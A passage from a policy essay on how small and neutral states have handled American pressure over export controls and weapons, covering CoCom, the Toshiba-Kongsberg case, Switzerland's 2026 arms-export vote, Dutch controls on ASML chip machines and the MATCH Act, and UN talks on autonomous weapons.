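Finland insisted on more freedom to trade than the other neutrals did. It stopped re-exporting Western goods but kept selling the Soviet Union its own tankers and copper, which were on the embargo list for part of the 1950s. Western governments tolerated these sales because they feared that a poorer Finland would move closer to Moscow. The United States had the same means of pressure against Finland as against Switzerland, but using them fully might have driven Finland into the Soviet sphere.

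### A Norwegian firm breaks the rules

Norway belonged to both NATO and CoCom and never refused the embargo, but a state-owned Norwegian company helped to break it. Soviet buyers wanted machines that could cut very quiet submarine propellers. To win a $17 million contract, the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine worked with Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, Norway's main arms maker, to pass off four large milling machines as less advanced ones, according to the Christian Science Monitor. Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. It told the Norwegian trade ministry that the controls were for simpler machinery and labelled some of the shipment as spare parts, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case*. The machines were running in Leningrad by late 1984.

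Norway admitted the violations in early 1987, but Japan did not until July, according to the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*. Furious members of Congress proposed banning Toshiba's products from the United States for two to five years, and both houses passed different versions of sanctions. Reagan agreed that the sale had helped the Soviet programme to quiet its submarines, though some quieter Soviet submarines were already at sea before the machines arrived. His administration preferred to rely on its allies. It argued in September 1987 that Norway and Japan had now strengthened their laws, according to the CIA (1987), and the problem went beyond two companies, according to a speech published by the Reagan Library (1987). Norway published the results of a seven-month investigation, partly to head off the legislation. The investigation found that Kongsberg's equipment had also reached the Soviet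 Union through other European countries and that two systems had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*.

Tech Monitor reported that the administration suspended both companies' bulk permission to buy American goods, so officials had to approve each sensitive purchase separately. In August 1988 Congress passed a trade law that barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from selling to the United States for three years, and barred their parent companies from American government contracts for the same period. The law also created general sanctions, which under the U.S. Code apply to violations after 23 August 1988.

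The United States sanctioned Norway's firm despite their alliance, but NATO's promise to defend Norway and American plans to reinforce it did not change. Congress punished this secret breach more severely than Washington had punished the neutrals' open refusals, probably because the breach seemed to have put American submarine crews at risk. In both cases, the pressure fell on companies that needed American goods or customers.

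CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. Austria, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland had cooperated with it from outside, and they joined the talks on its successor as full participants, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export control group those talks created. New Zealand was still cooperating on technology eight years after losing its American security guarantee.

### Switzerland refuses its customers

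Switzerland has long had its own re-export controls. A government that bought Swiss weapons normally had to promise not to pass them on without Swiss consent, and Swiss law forbade exports to countries at war. The law of neutrality does not require a neutral state to stop its private firms from selling arms, but any restriction it imposes must apply equally to both sides. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Switzerland adopted the European Union's economic sanctions against Russia but refused to let its customers give Swiss-made arms to Ukraine.

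In 2022, Switzerland refused to let Germany send Ukraine about 12,400 rounds of Swiss-made ammunition for the Gepard, an anti-aircraft tank that Ukraine was using against drones and missiles. It also refused to let Denmark give Ukraine about 20 Piranha armoured vehicles, and later turned down a Spanish request concerning two anti-aircraft guns. It did allow Swiss firms to keep supplying parts for weapons assembled in other countries, as long as the Swiss share stayed below a set limit.

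The customers found other suppliers. The German arms maker Rheinmetall, whose Zurich subsidiary had made the Gepard ammunition, set up a production line in Germany. The German government ordered 300,000 rounds from it in February 2023, and the first deliveries followed that September. The Swiss refusal delayed the ammunition by more than a year, and some of the work left Switzerland permanently. Swiss manufacturers also reported that a German tender had excluded Swiss bidders and that Dutch members of parliament wanted to stop buying from Switzerland.

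Swiss arms exports fell 30 per cent in two years, from a record 955 million francs in 2022 to 697 million in 2023 and 665 million in 2024. The record year included more than 200 million francs of sales to Qatar, largely air defence equipment for the football World Cup, which were unlikely to continue, so the underlying fall was smaller. In spring 2026 Swissinfo's *Swiss to vote on exporting war materiel* referred to exports of almost 1 billion francs. If that was the latest annual figure, sales had recovered before the law changed. Swiss firms may still have lost orders because of the refusal, since European governments were buying far more weapons than before the war, and a supplier's share of a growing market can shrink without its sales falling.

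Swiss industry feared lasting damage from the old arms export law. About 80 per cent of Swiss military exports go to other European countries, according to government figures cited in *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* (Keaten, 2026). The business federation economiesuisse argued in *Sicherheit als Standortfaktor* (2026) that the home market was too small to support Swiss manufacturers. The industry association Swissmem called the old law a "NATO-Blocker" in its *Faktenblatt Kompakt* because it could have cut off supplies to NATO members when they were at war.

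### The vote of November 2026

Parliament changed the law on 19 December 2025. The Social Democrats, the Greens, a small Protestant party and several campaign groups demanded a referendum, and the Swiss Federal Chancellery (2026) counted 58,767 valid signatures, more than the 50,000 required. On 29 November 2026, 54.3 per cent of voters approved the change.

Swiss firms may now supply 36 partner states, including most of western Europe and the United States, even if those states are at war, as long as the sale is compatible with neutrality and with Swiss foreign and security policy. Buyers no longer always have to promise to ask Switzerland before passing weapons on, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026). The government can still demand that promise when it sees reason to, and in exceptional cases it may depart from its normal export criteria.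 The president, Guy Parmelin, said that Swiss arms makers had to stay in their partners' supply chains and make themselves indispensable to them.

Opponents fear that Swiss weapons will end up in civil wars. Evelyne Schmid, a specialist in international law at the University of Lausanne, told the legal magazine plädoyer (2026) that the buyer's promise is the main safeguard against this, and that without it an unwelcome recipient needs only a middleman to get the weapons, as the war in Sudan shows. American officials had much the same worry about Austria in the 1980s. The Swiss foreign ministry (EDA) points out in its *Faktenblatt Neutralität und Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial* that the law of neutrality binds Switzerland whatever its own statutes provide.

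Foreign governments could bring this change about without threatening Switzerland, since they could buy elsewhere and Swiss manufacturers lobbied for it at home. The American embargo had put similar but much stronger pressure on Swiss and Austrian firms, because nobody else could supply what the United States withheld. Switzerland had no such leverage over Germany, which replaced the Swiss ammunition within about eighteen months.

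Direct sales of Swiss arms to Ukraine remain illegal. A partner state that buys Swiss ammunition under the new law may be able to send it there without asking Switzerland, unless the Swiss government required the buyer to promise otherwise at the time of the sale.

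## The Netherlands and the machines that make advanced chips

Germany could replace its Swiss ammunition, but nobody has managed to replace the most advanced machines that ASML builds in the Netherlands, which leading chipmakers need. The Dutch government decides which of these machines can be exported, and since 2018 the United States has pressed it to keep them from China. The government has delayed decisions and agreed to less than the United States wanted, then later agreed to more, but it has never rejected controls in principle. It has flatly rejected only a bill before the US Congress in 2026 that would let the United States make these decisions instead.

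### How light prints a chip

A chip is a small piece of silicon that can hold billions of switches, called transistors. To make one, a factory coats a disc of silicon with a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating, and other machines etch the pattern into the silicon. The factory repeats this dozens of times to build up layers. Finer patterns fit more transistors into the same space, so the chip can do more calculations with the same electricity.

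The fineness of the pattern depends largely on the wavelength of the light. The better deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre. The best of these are immersion machines, which keep a film of water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, which glass absorbs, so they steer it with mirrors in a vacuum. One of the newest EUV machines is roughly the size of a school bus and weighs 180 tons, according to Reuters.

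ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. Its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up on the technology, which took ASML about two decades and billions of euros to get working. ASML also had help that a newcomer would struggle to assemble. In the late 1990s it joined a US research programme that drew on government laboratories. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors. Intel, Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC invested in ASML in 2012, and a year later ASML bought Cymer, a San Diego company that makes light sources.

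TSMC uses EUV machines to make the chips that Nvidia designs for training and running AI models. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, but Chinese factories can partly make up for this by using immersion machines to expose the same layer several times. This is slower and spoils more chips. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has made AI chips for Huawei this way, which is why American officials sought limits on immersion machines after EUV exports to China were blocked.

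### A licence that ran out

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell a $150 million EUV machine to a Chinese customer that news reports identified as SMIC. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, Washington first looked for a way to block the sale directly. American rules let it require a licence for many foreign products going to China if American parts made up more than 25 per cent of their value. The US Commerce Department audited the machine and found that its American parts fell short of that threshold.

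The Americans therefore had to persuade the Dutch, and held at least four rounds of talks with them. In June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged the prime minister, Mark Rutte, to block the sale. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, he received an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology. The licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not issue another.

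The Dutch government did not publicly refuse ASML a licence to ship its EUV machine to China, but in January 2020 the company was still waiting for an answer to a new application. The delay kept the machine out of China, as Washington wanted, and spared The Hague from turning China down in public. ASML could not ship because it had no Dutch licence. Fortune (2024) attributes the ban to American rules imposed in 2019, but American rules did not cover the machine that year.

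### American law and a Dutch machine

Washington has since extended the reach of its law. The foreign direct product rule is a wider version of the technical-data rule that Austrian and Swedish firms faced in the 1980s. Under it, the United States claims authority over a foreign product, even one with no American parts, if the maker used certain American technology or software, or a factory whose main equipment came from such technology. In 2020 Washington applied a version of this rule to Huawei, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips, although it is a Taiwanese company and made them in Taiwan.

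Since October 2022, another rule has required American citizens and residents to get permission before helping advanced Chinese chip factories, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

ASML is vulnerable to American pressure because its EUV light sources come from San Diego, it buys other American components, and it employs thousands of Americans. Washington could claim authority over the finished machine or cut off the parts. Cutting off all the parts would also hurt Intel and every other chipmaker waiting for a machine, so American lawmakers have suggested forbidding American components only in tools bound for China, according to Tom's Hardware.

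### What The Hague agreed to after 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of advanced chip-making equipment to China. A legal analysis on JD Supra estimated that the restrictions could set the Chinese industry back by a decade, but that China might recover within a couple of years if Dutch and Japanese companies filled the gap. The Netherlands therefore had bargaining power. Silicon UK's *Dutch Minister Queries Compliance Over US Chinese Export Controls* reported that in January 2023, two days before Prime Minister Rutte was to meet President Biden, the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, warned on Dutch television that the country might not follow the American rules.

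The three governments reached a deal later that month. Schreinemacher explained the Dutch part to parliament on 8 March and said the government had chosen the new controls "surgically", according to Export Compliance Daily (2023). From 1 September 2023 ASML needed a licence to export its most advanced immersion machines anywhere outside the European Union. The Dutch government did not copy the American list, name China or ban any sale outright. ASML could still sell its older immersion models, and it expected no material effect on its finances, according to DigiTimes.

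The Dutch government also licensed ASML to keep shipping some of the newly controlled machines until January 2024, but Washington wanted those shipments to stop sooner. When Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called about them, Dutch officials told the Americans to contact ASML directly, according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore. ASML cancelled some of the orders. It said on 1 January that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence, so the government seems to have given way as well.

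In October 2023 the United States, acting alone, lowered the threshold for American content from 25 per cent to zero for two older immersion models going to advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government put those models under its own licensing, accepting the restriction but regaining the authority to administer it. That December the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to many foreign chip-making tools but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own. The exemption is the clearest concession the Dutch have won, and it came much sooner than the licensing privileges Austria sought in the 1980s.

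The Dutch government conceded less on servicing. In April 2024 the United States was urging it to stop Dutch companies from maintaining sensitive machines that Chinese factories already owned. An immersion machine needs regular parts, software and adjustment, so a ban would gradually have disabled equipment that ASML had sold legally. The Dutch government did not order a general halt, but it added some measuring and inspection equipment to its licensing list from April 2025.

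### Is it Dutch security or American pressure?

Dutch ministers say they restrict these machines to protect the Netherlands. In late 2024 a member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, asked how the government would keep ASML from becoming a pawn in the American contest with China. The government answered that the country makes its own decisions to protect its national security, according to the Tweede Kamer record. In her 2023 letter, Schreinemacher argued that chips have great strategic importance for future military uses, as WorldECR's *Dutch confirm additional semiconductor export controls* (2023) reported. She also aimed to keep the Netherlands from becoming dependent on others and to preserve its technological lead.

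The Dutch government had grounds for concern. In February 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken information about its technology, and a year later Dutch military intelligence reported that Chinese state hackers had broken into a defence network. Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025) reports that the prime minister, Dick Schoof, described the Netherlands and the United States as "aligned" on China but expected more American pressure.

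The timing fits poorly with the official account. The Hague licensed an EUV sale in 2018 but changed its mind after a year of American lobbying, and it adopted the later restrictions after Washington had requested or imposed them. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes Dutch and Japanese steps as often discreet and partly a response to American pressure, with an eye to limiting Chinese retaliation. Most plausibly, the Dutch accept the purpose of the controls, and the Americans have largely set their timing and extent. If the Dutch government shared none of Washington's worries, it would probably have dropped the EUV restriction within seven years, or at least asked for something in return.

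Dutch policy also differs from American policy in principle. It rests on a European Union regulation that treats all destinations alike and requires officials to judge each application separately, whereas Washington prefers to refuse nearly all exports to a whole country or a listed company. In *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen*, the trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), told parliament that export control is not an export ban.

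### The MATCH Act

The dispute became much sharper in April 2026, when members of both American parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), in its original text, would give American officials 150 days, extendable once by up to 90, to get allied suppliers to adopt matching controls. If an ally did not comply, the United States would have to control that ally's equipment itself.

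The draft covered every immersion machine "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Overlay is how precisely a machine lines up one layer with the next, and Dutch rules use it to decide which machines need a licence. The draft also lowered the American content threshold to zero and extended to products containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology. Almost every modern machine would meet that definition, because most chip design software is American.

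The bill's sponsors argued that American companies faced stricter limits than their foreign competitors, which Senator Pete Ricketts said "puts American companies last" (*Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, Rep. Baumgartner's office). The complaint is fair for etching tools, which American, Japanese and Chinese firms all make, but it does not apply to immersion lithography machines, which no American company makes.

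Allies and American technology companies objected, and within two weeks the House sponsor offered a narrower version. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026) reported that it dropped the countrywide limits on a type of etching tool made by Lam Research of California and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Servicing machines at listed factories would still require a licence, but officials would no longer have to refuse one. The new version kept the countrywide ban on ASML's immersion machines. A House committee approved it by 36 votes to 8, according to the bill tracker *S.4281 · H.R.8170 · 119th Congress*.

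In June the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington to argue against the bill. On the same trip he signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on supply chains for chips and AI (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). He told reporters that "cooperation by force" would be undesirable (The Standard, *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*). That month the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML that an EUV machine might be operating in China, which ASML denied.

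By November, supporters of the MATCH Act wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress rarely rejects. Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Dutch MPs wrote to Congress that the act could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*). The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also took the Dutch side. If the act becomes law, the Dutch government plans to consider European countermeasures and ask Washington not to enforce it, according to a Reuters report cited in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*).

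In early December Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said that the bill was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. Sjoerdsma was returning to Washington for two more days of talks, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

### What the controls have cost

The Netherlands' losses over ASML are in trade, and so far they have been hard to find in the company's accounts. The country has lost no security guarantee, intelligence or access to American officials.

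| Year | China's share of ASML's sales | Change in Dutch controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | None |
| 2023 | 26% | Licences for the newest immersion machines |
| 2024 | 36% | Licences for two older immersion models |
| 2025 | 33% | Licences for some measuring and inspection tools |
| 2026 | About 20% (company forecast) | The government opposes the American bill |

Chinese customers bought more as the rules tightened, partly because they feared the next round would shut them out. The fall in 2026 looks worse than it is because sales to other countries have grown quickly. Quell reports that ASML had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter and that its net profit rose to €5 billion from €2.1 billion a year earlier. ASML would have earned more without the controls, but nobody can say how much more.

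IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the Act would put up to $9 billion of sales at risk, and Sjoerdsma has warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. JPMorgan expects the Act to cut ASML's 2028 revenue by about 10 per cent, according to a Taiwanese report, 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026). JPMorgan's figure seems more likely if Congress passes the narrower version, since ASML could still sell older, non-immersion machines. As a minister trying to stop the bill, Sjoerdsma also had a reason to describe the worst case.

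China has retaliated, though rarely against ASML. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its first licensing rules, Beijing announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. The controls also affected the United States and Japan. The Netherlands suffered more directly in October 2025, after its government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China stopped Nexperia's Chinese factory from exporting chips, and European carmakers began to run short. In November the Dutch minister suspended the order that gave the government control.

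A newer Chinese decree allows countermeasures against foreign laws that apply outside the countries that passed them, and Beijing has announced a list of foreign organisations and people who help to carry out such laws, Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament in June. If the MATCH Act passes, ASML could face American penalties for servicing a Chinese factory and Chinese penalties for refusing to.

### Does a chokepoint protect the country that has it?

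In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this kind of pressure weaponized interdependence. They argued that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a government with authority over a hub can use it against others if it also has suitable laws and agencies. It can watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Earlier scholars, including Keohane, had emphasised how shared networks make states depend on one another and can restrain them. One of Farrell and Newman's examples is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks, which cut off Iranian banks in 2012 after American pressure and a European Union decision.

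ASML gives the Netherlands less power than a simple reading of the argument suggests. The Dutch government has authority over a company that nobody can replace, and its licensing system works. But ASML's machine depends on suppliers in San Diego and elsewhere, and the United States has authority over those suppliers and has much more aggressive export laws. American lawmakers have also tried to use the panopticon effect. According to IO+, a House committee asked ASML for a list of its 30 most important Chinese customers and details of the equipment it had sent them.

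The Dutch had some leverage because their machines were hard to replace. Washington needed their agreement in 2019, when American law did not apply to the EUV machine, and again in 2023, when Dutch sales could have undone much of the American policy. Each time the Dutch could bargain over timing and scope, and in 2024 their controls earned them an exemption. A country whose companies made easily replaceable machines would not have had four rounds of talks and a White House briefing, but it would also have faced much less pressure.

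Dutch leverage was smaller than ASML's monopoly suggests, because the Netherlands cannot credibly threaten to use that monopoly against the United States. Withholding machines from Intel or TSMC would ruin ASML's main business and anger the country that protects the Netherlands. Washington can restrict ASML's sales to China and leave the rest of its trade alone, so being indispensable to Western chipmakers does little to protect those sales. The April revision of the MATCH Act is consistent with this. It removed a restriction that would have affected Lam Research, an American company, but kept the one on ASML's machines.

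ASML's position may protect it better from China. Chinese factories still need its machines, so Beijing has had good reason not to attack the company directly and has applied pressure through metals and Nexperia's chips instead. That protection will weaken if Chinese companies learn to make their own immersion machines. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would only speed them up. American lawmakers want to block spare parts as well, because they think China will replace foreign equipment anyway and that the parts help it do so.

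## Autonomous weapons and the small states that want a treaty

While Dutch ministers were resisting American demands over ASML, a Dutch ambassador was chairing talks in Geneva about weapons that choose their own targets. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and many other countries want those talks to produce a treaty, but the United States prefers voluntary principles and expects its partners to leave military AI to them. These small states refuse only that expectation. Nobody has asked them to host a weapon or to stop selling one. Washington pressed them much harder from 2025, when it began voting against them.

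### How much human control?

Once someone launches an autonomous weapon or switches it on, its sensors and software select and attack targets without further human action. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross warns that users probably will not know who or what such a weapon will strike, or when and where.

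A drone that patrols ten square kilometres and attacks anything resembling a tank is an autonomous weapon, while one that a pilot steers into a tank by video link is not. Some drones used in Ukraine fall in between. Jamming often cuts the radio link shortly before impact, so the pilot marks a target and the drone flies the last few hundred metres on its own. Most definitions would not count these drones as autonomous because a person picks the target, but new software could probably turn them into autonomous weapons.

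For decades, ships have carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. These guns fit the definition of an autonomous weapon, but few governments want to ban them. Most proposals therefore have two tiers, a ban on the worst weapons and limits on the rest. The United Nations and the ICRC want to prohibit weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons that target people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes limiting the kinds of target, the area and the length of time in which a weapon may operate, and requiring that a person can switch it off. Automated Decision Research's *Convergences in state positions on human control* (2023) lists limits on time and area among the points on which governments were moving closer to agreement.

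Governments disagree more about the general standard. Campaigners and the ICRC ask for "meaningful human control". The Pentagon's directive, revised in January 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither phrase requires a person to approve every shot. But meaningful control suggests that someone understands a particular attack and can stop it, whereas a commander could exercise appropriate judgment just by deciding to launch a well-tested weapon.

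### Talks that any member can stop

Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the consensus forum in Geneva that failed to ban landmines and cluster munitions. Its members took up the subject in 2013 and held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal group of government experts has met since 2017 and agreed in 2019 on eleven guiding principles, one of which is that the laws of war apply to these weapons. A review conference in 2021 ended without an agreement to negotiate a treaty.

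The convention has 128 members, and any one of them can block a decision. A government can also use up meeting time without openly opposing anything. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the meetings, describes states refusing to confirm the rules of procedure, keeping observers out and insisting that a meeting be informal.

In 2023 the members asked the experts to draft elements of an "instrument", a word chosen because it could mean a treaty or a set of promises. The Netherlands, whose ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group, noted that this was its first three-year mandate and that members hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. In September 2025, 42 states declared that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft. The group still needed the whole three years. In den Bosch was calling for urgent progress when Le Poidevin (2026) reported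 on the talks for Reuters in March. On 5 September the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that all 128 countries had agreed on a text, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). It contained a definition and some basic principles, as reported by Burkhalter, in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*

Some governments that want a treaty defend the consensus rule. Switzerland told the convention's members in 2025 that it supported negotiations and considered Geneva the most suitable place for them. Geneva's main attraction is that the countries building the weapons are present. The forum has also worked before. In 1995 its members banned laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had deployed them. But it last adopted new rules restricting a weapon in 1996, when it dealt with mines. A 2003 protocol covers only the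 clearing of unexploded munitions.

### Costa Rica, Austria and a tour of conferences

Supporters of a treaty stayed in the Geneva talks while building pressure elsewhere. In February 2023 Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948, hosted a regional conference at which 32 Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiation of a binding agreement. A summit of Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries endorsed the conference's text the next month, according to the ICRC. Luxembourg held a conference that April and the Philippines held one in December, and Sierra Leone hosted one for West African governments in 2024.

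Austria held the largest meeting, in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024, with more than 140 countries. Its foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, said this generation faced a moment like Robert Oppenheimer's with the atomic bomb. The chair issued a summary that governments could support, but the conference did not negotiate a text. Austria had used the same method against nuclear weapons ten years earlier. In August 2024, Switzerland told the Geneva group that the Vienna meeting had shown broad interest in comprehensive global rules.

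This time Austria went to the General Assembly sooner. In 2023 Austria and 43 other sponsors introduced the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. The Assembly votes on such resolutions twice, first in its disarmament committee, where every member state has a seat, and then in a full session.

| Year | Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
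| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | Usually votes in December |

The Assembly figures for the first two years come from Human Rights Watch (2024), and those for 2025 come from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). The 2026 figure comes from *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty.

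None of these votes was for a treaty. The first resolution acknowledged "serious challenges and concerns" and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The second set up talks in New York, open to every state for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Ninety-six states attended the talks in May 2025. The third only encouraged further exchanges and asked the Geneva group to finish its draft "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called it "extremely disappointing" that the resolution did not reflect what most countries wanted.

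The mild wording brought in votes. India opposed the resolution in committee in 2023 but supported the third one and thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns (India, 2025). The large majorities are therefore evidence of wide concern about autonomous weapons, but much weaker evidence of how many governments would accept a ban. Russia has not softened its position, and the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) calls the goal of the resolution unacceptable. Moscow wants to keep the subject in the Geneva group, where it has a veto.

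### Washington changes its vote

Countries that supported Austria's resolution in 2023 and 2024 were voting with the United States. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia opposed it in the 2023 committee vote, according to Computer Weekly, a British trade magazine. Israel and Turkey abstained.

In 2025 the Trump administration voted against the UN resolution on autonomous weapons, along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Burundi and Israel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists every country that opposed the resolution or abstained. Poland and Turkey, which both abstained, are the only NATO allies of the United States on the list. Japan, South Korea and Australia are not on it. The split arose because the United States changed its position and nearly all its allies kept theirs.

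The same thing happened with a broader resolution on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea first put forward in 2024. It called for an exchange of views in Geneva and passed the full Assembly in 2025 by 167 votes to 5. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States had supported a similar text a year earlier. This time its delegation warned of global governance designed to impose "centralized control over a critical technology". Klare links the change to Donald Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI.

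### The voluntary route

American diplomats used to be able to offer an alternative to a treaty, a political declaration that the State Department published in February 2023 at a summit on responsible military AI in The Hague and revised that November. Governments that endorsed it pledged to use military AI in line with the laws of war, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators, test the systems, and be able to switch off any that behaved unexpectedly. The declaration has no legal force, and the revised version dropped a statement about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons.

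Nearly sixty states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. Austria, Belgium and Ireland endorsed it because they saw no contradiction between promising good conduct now and asking for a treaty later, so the declaration did not force America's partners to choose between the two.

The Netherlands and South Korea set up the summits to bring the major military powers into one conversation. At the first, in The Hague, about sixty governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about sixty endorsed a somewhat more specific "blueprint for action", but China declined. The third met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 signed a set of twenty principles, which included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. Britain,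 Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China declined.

By 2026 the two leading military AI powers would not sign a non-binding text that most of Washington's closest allies found harmless. This weakens one of the better arguments for voluntary rules, that they keep the main builders involved when a treaty would drive them away. It is less clear why so many other countries also did not sign. Some may have followed the Americans, and others may not have had time to get approval at home.

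### The review conference of November 2026

In 2023, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. The convention's seventh review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, was the last realistic chance to start negotiating one by then. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres asked the delegates in a video message for a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

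Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. They wanted to complete a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. That is a looser standard than the joint statement of September 2025, in which 42 states said they were ready to start negotiations.

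The United States argued for voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law covered autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The delegates gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

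Most reports blame Russia more than the United States for the weaker outcome. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, attributed it to Russian opposition but also listed the United States and Israel among the states against binding rules. Under the consensus rule, Russia's objections were enough to stop the seven, so the United States never had to block the proposal alone. It is difficult to know how hard the United States would have fought if Russia had given way.

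Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. Beatrice Fihn, who led ICAN when it won the Nobel Peace Prize and now runs the advocacy group Lex International, described it as "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Fihn's description seems more accurate. The September text already contained a definition and principles, and the conference postponed the question that had divided its members since the beginning. The new mandate is still a little stronger than the old one, because the experts must now produce an instrument rather than just its elements.

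### Why nobody seems to have paid

Associated Press and Reuters reports on the conference describe pressure on the text but mention no threat against any government. This is weak evidence that there was none, because reporters at a conference seldom hear about a warning delivered in a capital. The Mattis letter to Sweden, for example, became public only because newspapers learned of it.

Still, there are good reasons to expect little punishment. As long as the talks need consensus, the United States can block a treaty by withholding its agreement, which does it much less harm than a quarrel with an ally. Like the signatories of the landmine treaty, its opponents are also too numerous to single out. Belgium is the most exposed of the seven because it is the only one in NATO, but it probably hosts American nuclear bombs, so the United States has its own reasons to avoid a dispute there.

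The supporters also have not yet refused anything that affects American forces, but a treaty would change this. If it banned assistance, as the earlier weapons treaties do, officers from member states would need a provision like Article 21 of the cluster munition convention before they could safely work in an American-led headquarters. New Zealand could face this problem early if it joins AUKUS Pillar II and its undersea drone project. A drone that only navigates by itself would not be a problem, but one that could choose a submarine to attack might be.

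### Would a ban without the builders be empty?

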